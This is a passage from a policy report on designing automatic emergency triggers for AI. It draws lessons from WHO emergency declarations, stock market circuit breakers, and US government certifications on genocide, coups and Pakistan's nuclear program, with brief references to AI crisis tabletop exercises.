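This is mildly reassuring for emergency triggers. Political loyalty may distort how people read a finding, but there is little evidence that expertise makes the distortion worse. However, the table task tests only whether people can work out what the figures imply. A government could interpret the institutes' figures correctly and still claim they were faked.

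### Public opinion on AI danger

Kahan and colleagues argue that very few facts become symbols of political loyalty. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. But views of AI's dangers have become somewhat partisan in the United States. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

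People still broadly agree across party lines that AI needs controls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten US adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Neither party has enough supporters to produce majorities that large alone.

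Americans are more divided about what they would give up to reduce the risk from AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump voters were especially likely to value keeping the lead. The public might therefore believe a finding and still oppose the response it mandates. A suspension that also bound China might be more popular, since the United States would not have to slow down alone.

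People who disagree about AI danger often agree on many of the facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces opposing arguments about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) to the premises where they first diverge. About 40% of these premises were beliefs about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and 19% were factual claims. The rest concerned values or definitions.

This adds to the case for narrow factual indicators, since two people with opposite expectations about AI could both accept that a copy was on a particular server. But these figures describe a general debate, and people may dispute facts more fiercely when a finding would shut down their own project.

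### AI crisis exercises

Officials and experts in some exercises have had to decide what an AI crisis was while it unfolded. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one such exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

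The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it, which made the government itself a faction.

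American participants had similar trouble identifying the cause of an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players advised the US president during a massive cyberattack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. The sample clause applies regardless of the cause, so players who wanted to identify the attacker first might have resisted it.

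Halfway through the exercise, the organizers told the players that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A real certifier would have to establish this and convince others of it. The organizers had also deliberately made the early evidence ambiguous. The organizers of *Responding to the Unknown*, an Institute for Security and Technology exercise about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, did the same. Such scenarios show how people handle unclear evidence, but not how often real evidence will be unclear.

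RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team. In the European exercises and the four American runs, the players all belonged to one government. They could disagree, but none represented a rival who gained from denying the crisis. Shamir and colleagues found that officials without an agreed trigger lost time, but did not compare them with a group that had one, so the finding does not show how much time a trigger would have saved.

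A better test would give two sets of players the same scenario but give only one set a written trigger. Each set would include a certifier that was sometimes wrong and a rival team with a reason to reject the certifier's finding.

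## How the World Health Organization declares an international emergency

Public health has had a written emergency trigger since 2007, when the current International Health Regulations took effect. The Regulations, which now have 197 member states, allow the elected head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the Director-General, to declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern. Directors-General have done so nine times, for H1N1 influenza (2009), polio (2014), Zika (2016), COVID-19 (2020), mpox (2022 and 2024) and Ebola (2014, 2019 and 2026).

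The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the latest changes to the Regulations. It defines an emergency as "an extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases, deaths or affected countries, and the Regulations do not define "extraordinary".

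### From a first case to a declaration

The process usually starts with the government of the country where the event occurs. That government must tell WHO about even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. Once a laboratory has identified one of these diseases, the health ministry does not have to judge whether to report it. Gomez and colleagues used this list as their precedent for AI incidents. After a country notifies WHO, the Director-General still has to decide whether to declare an international emergency.

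For other events, the government answers four questions set out in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Does the event seriously affect public health?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is it reasonably likely to spread to other countries?
- Are other countries reasonably likely to restrict trade or travel because of it?

*Global Public Health Security* explains that a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment if at least two answers are yes. The previous regulations covered only three diseases, so the questions greatly widened what governments must report. But two honest ministries could answer them differently, and the 24 hours start only when a ministry has assessed the event. The fourth question concerns how other countries will react rather than the disease itself, so a government that hides an outbreak because it expects a trade ban has in effect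 already answered yes to that question.

WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as the news media. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. However, "verification" in the Regulations means information that the state itself provides. WHO can offer to help assess the outbreak on site but cannot insist. If the government refuses and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

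The government of the country where an outbreak begins does not control all the evidence of it. When infected people or contaminated goods arrive from abroad, the receiving country should inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

Under Article 12 of the Regulations, if the Director-General believes that an emergency is under way, the Director-General must consult the affected state. If the two agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency.

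The Director-General chooses the committee from rosters of experts, and it should include at least one person nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case but may not ask for the meeting to be postponed. The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless renewed. States may adopt stricter measures. If those measures significantly interfere with international traffic, the state must inform WHO within 48 hours and explain its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. The Regulations therefore give the Director-General clear powers to certify an emergency but mandate almost no response to it.

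### Disputed declarations

Declarations have few legal consequences, but decisions about whether to make them are still disputed. The longest dispute concerned Ebola in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Emergency Committee advised against a declaration in October 2018 and again in April 2019, when it argued that a declaration would bring "no added benefit", although usefulness is not part of the legal definition.

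By the committee's next meeting, in June 2019, Ebola had reached Uganda and more than 1,400 people had died. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for the country and the region, but not an international one. It considered the risk of wider spread low and saw a high risk that an international declaration would damage the Congolese economy. On July 14 the authorities confirmed a case in Goma, a city of about a million people with an international airport. The Director-General declared an international emergency three days later, nine months after the first refusal.

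The committee accepted that the outbreak was real and deadly, so the dispute was over how to classify it. The committee's reasoning also shows that a certifier may withhold a finding because it worries about the people the response would hurt, even if no party is pressuring it.

The committee on COVID-19 took a week to change its advice. Its 15 members met on January 22–23 and again on January 30, 2020, according to Jee (2020), *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak*, an account by one of them. At the first meeting the members were divided, and they concluded that it was too early to declare an emergency. In their statement, they complained about the "restrictive binary nature" of the decision and suggested an intermediate level of alert. The Director-General declared an emergency after the second meeting, when there were 7,818 confirmed cases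 in 19 countries.

In 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, overrode the committee and declared an emergency over mpox. On June 23, when there were more than 2,100 cases, the committee had advised against a declaration. It met again on July 21, and nine members opposed a declaration while six supported one. Tedros declared the emergency two days later, when there were about 17,000 cases in 75 countries.

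The Director-General had clear legal authority, because the Regulations give him the final decision. If they had required a majority of the committee to agree, WHO would not have declared an emergency that week. But a government unhappy with such a decision can point out that most of WHO's own advisers opposed it.

*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compared the declarations for H1N1, the West African Ebola epidemic and Zika. It found that more severe outbreaks did not lead to faster declarations, and suggested that WHO acted sooner when American citizens were infected. WHO declared an emergency for H1N1 little more than a month after the virus emerged, when only three countries had cases. The West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August 8, 2014. Three outbreaks are too few to show why the timing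 differed.

### Why governments hesitate to report an outbreak

The government of the affected country usually has the first evidence, since it controls the hospitals and laboratories, but it also has the most to lose from sharing that evidence. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the Omicron coronavirus variant, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015), an independent review of WHO's response to the West African epidemic, found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for.

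In the earlier denial inequality, the affected country's net cost N comes mainly from responses that the Regulations do not require and WHO cannot prevent. The penalty for concealment, L, is small because the Regulations impose no fines or sanctions. A new committee of member states will review how governments carry out the Regulations, but the amendments require its work to be "non-punitive".

The Regulations make early reporting less risky for governments by requiring WHO to keep notifications largely confidential at first. WHO may share them more widely once it declares an emergency or confirms international spread, or when control measures are unlikely to succeed. But this protection ends when WHO declares an emergency, so a government that has already reported an outbreak has a reason to oppose the declaration.

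WHO has tried to persuade other countries not to impose bans. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General advised every country to keep its borders open and said closures "have no basis in science". He argued that they push travelers towards unmonitored crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to deliver help.

Research on COVID-19 suggests this goes too far as a general claim. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread of the 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (Chinazzi et al., 2020) used a computer model to estimate the effects of closing off Wuhan. The closure delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, but it reduced cases reaching other countries by nearly 80% until mid-February. In the model, even a 90% cut in travel to and from mainland China had only a modest effect on the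 epidemic unless transmission within communities also fell by at least half.

These estimates may not hold for Ebola, which spreads differently, but they help explain why governments ignore WHO's advice. A ban may give the country that imposes it some time to prepare, while the country that reported the outbreak bears much of the economic cost. Nobody can directly measure how many outbreaks governments conceal to avoid that cost, because successful concealment leaves no public record.

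### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On May 17, 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. He had consulted both countries' health ministers, but according to WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening an Emergency Committee. The committee met two days later and agreed.

A determined objector could have challenged his authority because Article 12 is ambiguous. It seems to allow a Director-General who agrees with the affected state to consult the committee only about recommendations, but it also lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before deciding whether an emergency exists. Because the two governments cooperated and the committee quickly agreed, an objector had little to gain from raising the issue.

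In the declaration, WHO also gave reasons for each part of the definition. It considered the event extraordinary partly because nobody knew its true size. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but there were 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many cases remained undetected. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo virus, the type of Ebola virus involved. The virus had already spread internationally, since two travelers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital. WHO argued that countries needed to coordinate to find out how far the virus had spread and to control it.

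The first published version of the statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital. A second test came back negative, and WHO corrected the statement with a note giving both the old and new wording. The correction did not weaken the finding, because the Kampala cases were enough to show international spread. If the declaration had relied on the Kinshasa case alone, a false positive would have given objectors a strong argument.

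The quick and largely undisputed declaration did not stop the epidemic. WHO issued temporary recommendations on May 22 (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). When the committee met again in August, Uganda had brought its outbreak under control and had detected no new cases since July 16. But the committee described the epidemic's continuing growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as "of grave concern" (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

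By November 24 the country had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, and Tedros had kept the emergency in force (Xinhua, *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research*, 2026). Fighting in the affected area was still hindering the response. The same declaration covered both countries, so the difference between them was probably due more to security and the size of the initial outbreak than to how WHO certified the emergency.

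### The new "pandemic emergency" level

WHO's member states amended the Regulations by consensus in June 2024, and most of the changes took effect on September 19, 2025. The main change to the trigger is a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only if an international emergency is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

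- The disease has spread widely within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

In May 2026 Tedros and the committee agreed that the Ebola epidemic did not meet this definition.

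The disputes over Ebola in 2018–19, COVID-19 in January 2020 and mpox in 2022 were about whether to declare an international emergency at all, so the new level would not have resolved them. A lower level might have let the committee issue a warning without a full declaration, but member states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert".

The amendments also require WHO to help countries obtain vaccines, medicines and other health products during an emergency. This could make declarations more attractive to poorer countries, although an affected state would have to weigh the promised help against the likely travel bans.

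Eleven states rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because they needed parliamentary approval before accepting new obligations. Germany, for instance, began ratification in July 2025. Its parliament has since adopted the necessary law, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*, though the law also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states.

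Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political reasons for rejecting the amendments, mainly a belief that the Regulations interfere with national sovereignty. Kennedy and Rubio (2025), the US health secretary and secretary of state, presented the rejection as part of a promise to fight for Americans in the international system in *Joint Statement by Secretary of Health and Human Services Robert F. Kennedy*. Tedros replied that the decision was based on "inaccuracies" and that the United States had helped negotiate the amendments (Health Policy Watch, *US rejection of international rules on health threats is based on inaccuracies*).

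The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that WHO's recommendations are still non-binding. Some governments disputed WHO's authority even though it could not order them to do anything. An AI agreement that required states to suspend training would give governments a much stronger reason to object. The rejections also create a practical problem, because if the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, these states can say they never accepted that level of alert.

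### Which features made findings harder to contest

The list of diseases that governments must always report leaves the least room for argument. A ministry can hide a case of smallpox or falsify a test, but it cannot admit the case and then claim it was too minor to report. However, the list's coverage is limited. COVID-19 was not on it because nobody had identified the disease when governments wrote the Regulations, so officials had to rely on the four broader questions. A similar list for AI would have the same weakness, since it could include only events its drafters had foreseen.

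Because one person makes the decision, a divided committee could not block the mpox declaration. The time limits also kept an affected state from delaying a decision indefinitely. But people can still question whether the process is fair. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, a 2026 article on African health security, notes that critics have frequently questioned the committees' membership and how they apply the criteria.

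The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, can now declare continental emergencies. It did so for mpox on August 13, 2024, a day before WHO declared an international one. The two agencies agreed in that case, but if they had disagreed, each government could have cited whichever finding suited it.

The broad definition of an emergency has been much easier to contest. Polio has remained an "extraordinary event" since 2014. WHO never declared an international emergency over MERS, a respiratory disease that reached more than 24 countries and had killed 876 people by May 2020. In 2026 the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health urged WHO to declare climate change an emergency too. The definition is flexible enough to cover new dangers, but that also makes it easy to argue for or against almost any declaration.

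For most of the system's history, a single yes-or-no decision has also had to serve several purposes. A declaration warns other countries and may bring help to the affected one, but it can prompt travel bans. The committee that considered Ebola in June 2019 could not warn other countries without risking the economic damage of such bans. Drafters of an AI trigger could separate the warning from the response by having the certifier publish its factual finding first and a different body decide on any response beyond a short automatic one.

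## Stock market trading halts that start automatically

A WHO declaration depends on one person's judgment, but US stock exchanges can stop trading without anyone deciding that there is an emergency. Their rule, the market-wide circuit breaker, uses the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists three thresholds.

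| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day.

Suppose the index closes at 7,700 on Monday. Early on Tuesday, a data system that serves all the exchanges calculates the thresholds as 7,161, 6,699 and 6,160. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new index value every second. If the index drops to 7,161 at 11:02, the system sends a message and the exchanges stop trading until 11:17. The index can then stay around 7,150 all afternoon without causing another halt. If it drops to 6,699 at 2:40 p.m., trading stops for another 15 minutes, but if it gets there at 3:26, trading continues. A drop to 6,160 at any time closes the market until Wednesday.

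The index is the indicator and the data system is the certifier. The exchanges carry out the mandated response in more than 9,000 securities, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

### How fixed thresholds age

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force argued that exchanges should design halts in advance rather than depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". In 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (12% of the index at the time) in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400.

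As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller and smaller fall in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but prices kept rising. On October 27, 1997, the Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., when it had lost only 4.54%. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The original 250-point threshold would have been a fall of about 3.2%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had dropped another 200 points, which closed the market for the day.

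SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low, and in 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages, starting at 10%. The thresholds now adjusted for rising prices, but someone still had to choose the percentages. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes, without a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have caused one, because the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the plunge began at 2:32. The exchanges adopted the current percentages, cut-off time and index in 2012.

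A limit on training compute would become outdated much as the 250-point threshold did. As developers find more efficient training methods, 10²⁵ FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Drafters could instead define a "frontier model" by comparison with the best current models and update the comparison by formula on fixed dates. The exchanges recalculate their thresholds every morning, so nobody has to renegotiate them during a crash.

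But a relative threshold has a drawback for AI that it does not have for share prices. A 7% fall is roughly as alarming at any index level, whereas a model that can do serious harm this year will still be able to do it next year, when it may no longer count as a frontier model. The sample clause might therefore also need a fixed list of dangerous models.

### The halts of March 2020

After 1997, the United States had no market-wide halts until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had four in ten days. The 7% threshold triggered all four.

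| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16 the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. An objector could have argued that the index was not yet a fair measure of the market. After the first halt, some members of an industry task force had questioned whether it made sense to stop trading so early in the day. They objected to the rule's design but did not deny that the index had fallen 7%, and they came to accept the rule as more halts followed.

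The trigger was automatic, but parts of the response were manual. Staff at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices settled after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the exchanges were reviewing their own rule, and prices might have settled without the halts.

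*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison method designed to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts increased trading and encouraged investors to buy the stocks that had fallen most. Overall, it suggests that the halts helped. But the finance professor Hui Chen says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market showed no obvious signs of having stopped working as the index neared the threshold, and that it "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

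Economists can thus disagree about whether the halts were useful while accepting that the index met the threshold. This suggests that parties can agree that an AI trigger requires a response without agreeing that the response is wise, at least when the response is mild.

### China's failed rule and the magnet effect

China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market closed early that day and again on January 7, and the authorities then dropped the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilize the market and added to volatility.

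One explanation is the magnet effect, a theory the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in 1994. As a halt approaches, traders who fear it will prevent them from selling later place their orders sooner. Those orders move the price further and make the halt more likely.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the risk of being unable to trade has the same result. Investors cannot adjust their holdings when news arrives during a halt, so owning shares becomes riskier as the market nears the threshold. Some investors sell, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. The paper also examines trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, contracts that closely track the index. As the market neared a threshold, price swings and trading volume rose, and further falls became more likely. This fits the model, although investors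 might also become more nervous in a falling market without a circuit breaker.

Other evidence from March 2020 suggests that traders do not rush to trade before a halt. The MWCB Working Group noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on March 11 without reaching the 7% threshold, and 12.18% on March 16 without reaching the 13% threshold. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports from its own study of the four halts that traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped. The federation represents exchanges, so it has an interest in the result. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to develop.

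The effect may depend on how far apart the thresholds are and what happens at the next one. In China, a market that reopened after a 5% fall was only two percentage points from closing for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to hurry. SEC staff and the exchanges suspected a similar problem in 1997, when the second threshold was also close to the first and reaching it closed the market. Under the current US rule, the threshold after 7% is 13%, and reaching it halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

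The developer who starts a training run a day early because it expects a finding is responding to the sample clause in the same way. Rushing could itself be dangerous if the developer skipped safety tests to start sooner. Drafters could remove the incentive by suspending every large run that began after the institutes opened their inquiry.

Economists have also proposed different indicators. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that the magnet effect is weaker if the threshold is a level of volatility rather than a price. Chen proposes that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. That might prevent unnecessary halts, but someone would have to judge what counts as disorderly, and traders could dispute that judgment.

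### South Korea's frequent halts in 2026

South Korea's stock market has had frequent automatic halts. The Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when KOSPI, its main share index, falls 8%. On November 6, 2026, it did so three minutes after opening, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that this was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year.

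South Korea also has a milder trigger called a sidecar. If futures on the main index move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computer-driven "program" trading for five minutes. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the main market by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. The rules date from 2001, and market experts told Im that they were outdated. So percentage thresholds can become outdated too if large daily price movements become common.

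On two consecutive days in July, a sidecar, which suspends program trading for five minutes, failed to stop the market's fall and a full circuit breaker followed. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports critics' concern that orders may pile up during the suspension and that investors may rush to trade before the threshold is reached. An economist quoted in the article blames an overheated market instead. The United States abolished its own sidecars in 1999, but Korea's exchange still uses the rule, and on November 23 it suspended program trading for the second session in a row.

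The Korean arguments, like those in the United States, are about whether the mechanism works, and nobody quoted in these reports denies that prices reached the threshold. But frequent triggers can make people doubt that an emergency exists. If an AI trigger went off every few days, developers would have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, and they might get one just before a serious event.

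### Which features an AI trigger could copy

Anyone can look up the S&P 500, and the company that calculates it publishes its method, so a trader could not plausibly deny that it had fallen 7%. No single public number tracks the danger from AI. Training compute measures only the size of a training run, and test results do not show where copies of a model are running. Outsiders could repeat a certifier's measurements only if they had access to the evidence.

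The index is updated every second, so nobody can accuse the certifier of choosing a convenient moment to look, as they could accuse an institute that inspects a data center after a tip-off. Parties could agree on a fixed inspection schedule or monitor known data centers continuously, but neither method would cover a server they did not know about.

The index is also hard to move because it combines trades in hundreds of stocks. The MWCB Working Group rejected using a single traded product instead. In December 2020, a burst of orders pushed the price of one large S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. An AI trigger could only partly copy the index's use of many inputs. Certifiers could combine different kinds of evidence, but they would have too few pieces about a single event to average out an error.

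Even the index had one weak point, because a single company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculated it. The company compared results from three data centers, but the group still wanted a separate organization to calculate the index independently. The sample clause uses three institutes for the same reason.

A 15-minute halt costs most traders little, so N is small in the earlier inequality and there is little reason to deny that the trigger was met. The 14-day suspension in the sample clause is 1,344 times as long. Drafters could begin with an automatic pause of a day or two and extend it only if further evidence confirmed the finding. Developers can save a training run and resume it later, so a pause is largely reversible, although they may not recover a lost lead. Prices can recover after a halt, but the danger that triggers an AI pause may be irreversible. For example, a thief who has copied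 a model's weights will still have them when the pause ends.

The halt also applies to every trader, and few can know whether the next halt will help or hurt them. The sample clause likewise suspends everyone's large training runs, but a developer about to start a run would lose more than the others. Traders cannot ignore a halt, because the exchanges stop accepting trades, but under the sample clause each developer would have to stop its own work. Cloud companies could enforce a pause on developers that rent their computers, but not on those that own their data centers.

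Rehearsals are easier for AI developers to copy. The US data systems test the halt procedure four times a year, and the working group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test each year. Developers could rehearse their response to a simulated finding, which would show whether anyone on duty had the authority and technical means to stop a training run.

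## When a finding carries heavy consequences: coups, genocide, nuclear programs and famine

A trading halt lasts 15 minutes, and hardly anyone denies that prices reached the threshold. The denial inequality predicts that severe responses lead to denial, so a finding that could end a billion dollars of aid or draw a country into a war should meet much more resistance. Three episodes in US foreign policy fit this prediction. In each, the US government was both the certifier and the party that would have had to respond.

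### Rwanda and the word "genocide"

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing or certain other acts "committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. States that join agree to prevent and punish it, but the Convention does not specify what they must do when it happens in another country.

In April 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu. US officials soon worried about calling the killings genocide, according to declassified documents collected by Ferroggiaro (2001). A Pentagon discussion paper of May 1 warned that a genocide finding could commit the government to "do something". By mid-May, State Department analysts estimated that 200,000 to 500,000 people were dead, and a department lawyer saw "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred.

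Officials then drafted a memo asking Secretary of State Warren Christopher to let them say that genocide had occurred. The version he approved on May 21 let spokespeople say only that "acts of genocide" had occurred. *By Any Other Name* (Buchwald and Keith, 2019), a study of how the US government decides whether to use the word "genocide", found that the State Department later told its staff the two phrases had the same legal significance.

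The department's lawyers had also advised that neither phrase would oblige the United States to act. A White House legal adviser agreed, but added that a finding would "increase political pressure to do something about it", as New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported when his memo became public. On June 10, two months into the killing, a reporter asked the State Department, "How many acts of genocide does it take to make genocide?" Christopher gave way that evening and said he had no hesitancy in using the word.

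Ten years later the department handled Darfur, in western Sudan, differently. Secretary of State Colin Powell sent investigators to interview refugees and then told the Senate that genocide had occurred. He added that "no new action is dictated by this determination". Neither the definition nor the department's view that the Convention created no duty to act abroad had changed. But Powell did not expect the finding to force him to act, and the administration hoped to use it to press other governments.

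### Egypt and the coup that nobody certified

US law stops most aid to a government if the country's "duly elected head of government is deposed by military coup d'etat or decree", or by a coup in which the military plays a decisive role. On July 3, 2013, the Egyptian army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and replaced him with an interim president. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argued that the law plainly applied, because it makes no exception for presidents who have become unpopular.

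A finding that a coup had taken place would have ended $1.55 billion in annual aid. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Obama administration and majorities of both parties in Congress wanted the aid to continue. The administration did not deny that there had been a coup, but the State Department's spokesperson said that the law "does not require us to make a formal determination" and that making one was not in the national interest, according to a briefing transcript published by Lawfare.

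The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) notes that the law sets no deadline or format for certifying a coup. The sample clause has the same gap, because it specifies what follows if two institutes make a finding but does not require them to reach a decision.

By October the administration was withholding most military aid to Egypt anyway. Officials told congressional aides they had quietly decided to follow the coup law, although they still would not say whether there had been a coup (Arab News' *US quietly observes coup law on Egypt aid, but shuns term* (2013)). They seem to have objected less to suspending aid than to losing control over when it could resume. After a formal finding of a coup, restricted aid can generally restart only when the secretary of state certifies that a democratically elected government has taken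 office.

After presidents were overthrown in Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010, the United States also suspended aid without invoking the law, so officials could restart some programs when they chose. The State Department called the events in Honduras a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", because the legislature and courts had endorsed them. Congress later removed the word "military" from the provision's title. In Niger's case, the department pointed out that the president had extended his own rule, which suggested that he was no longer "duly elected", a phrase the law does not define.

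### Pakistan's nuclear program

Staying silent, which kept aid flowing to Egypt, would have ended aid to Pakistan. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, the United States could give Pakistan aid only if the president certified in writing each year that the country "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one.

They did so every year until 1990, although evidence of a weapons program kept growing. Pakistan was the main channel for US support to the Afghans fighting Soviet troops, and cutting its aid would have put that support at risk. When Ronald Reagan certified Pakistan in October 1986, intelligence reports inside his administration described dramatic recent progress towards a weapon, according to a press clipping in the CIA's files.

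The next year's evidence was stronger. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) describes an August 1987 meeting at which a senior US diplomat told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that his country had enriched uranium to more than 90%, which is weapons grade. Zia had promised to stop at 5%. He answered that the US government would "have to accept my word". On December 17, an American jury convicted Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy special steel for enriching uranium. The same day, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.

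The certification may have been literally true. Enriched uranium is not a bomb, and Pakistan later argued that it did not "possess" one because it had not put the parts together. Pressler (1995), the amendment's sponsor, mocked this reasoning in *Pakistan and the F-16's*, telling the Senate that by that logic Pakistan could build hundreds of weapons and leave the last screw loose on each. But he also described the amendment as a compromise without which aid might have ended in 1985. President Carter had cut off aid in 1979 under an earlier law that used uranium enrichment as its threshold, and Congress waived that law two years later. By moving the threshold to possession, Congress allowed aid to continue while Pakistan came closer to a bomb.

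The last certification was no more informative than the others. In *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, Bush (1989) certified both points in one sentence that repeated the law's wording and gave no evidence. In 1990 he could no longer certify them, and the United States withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered.

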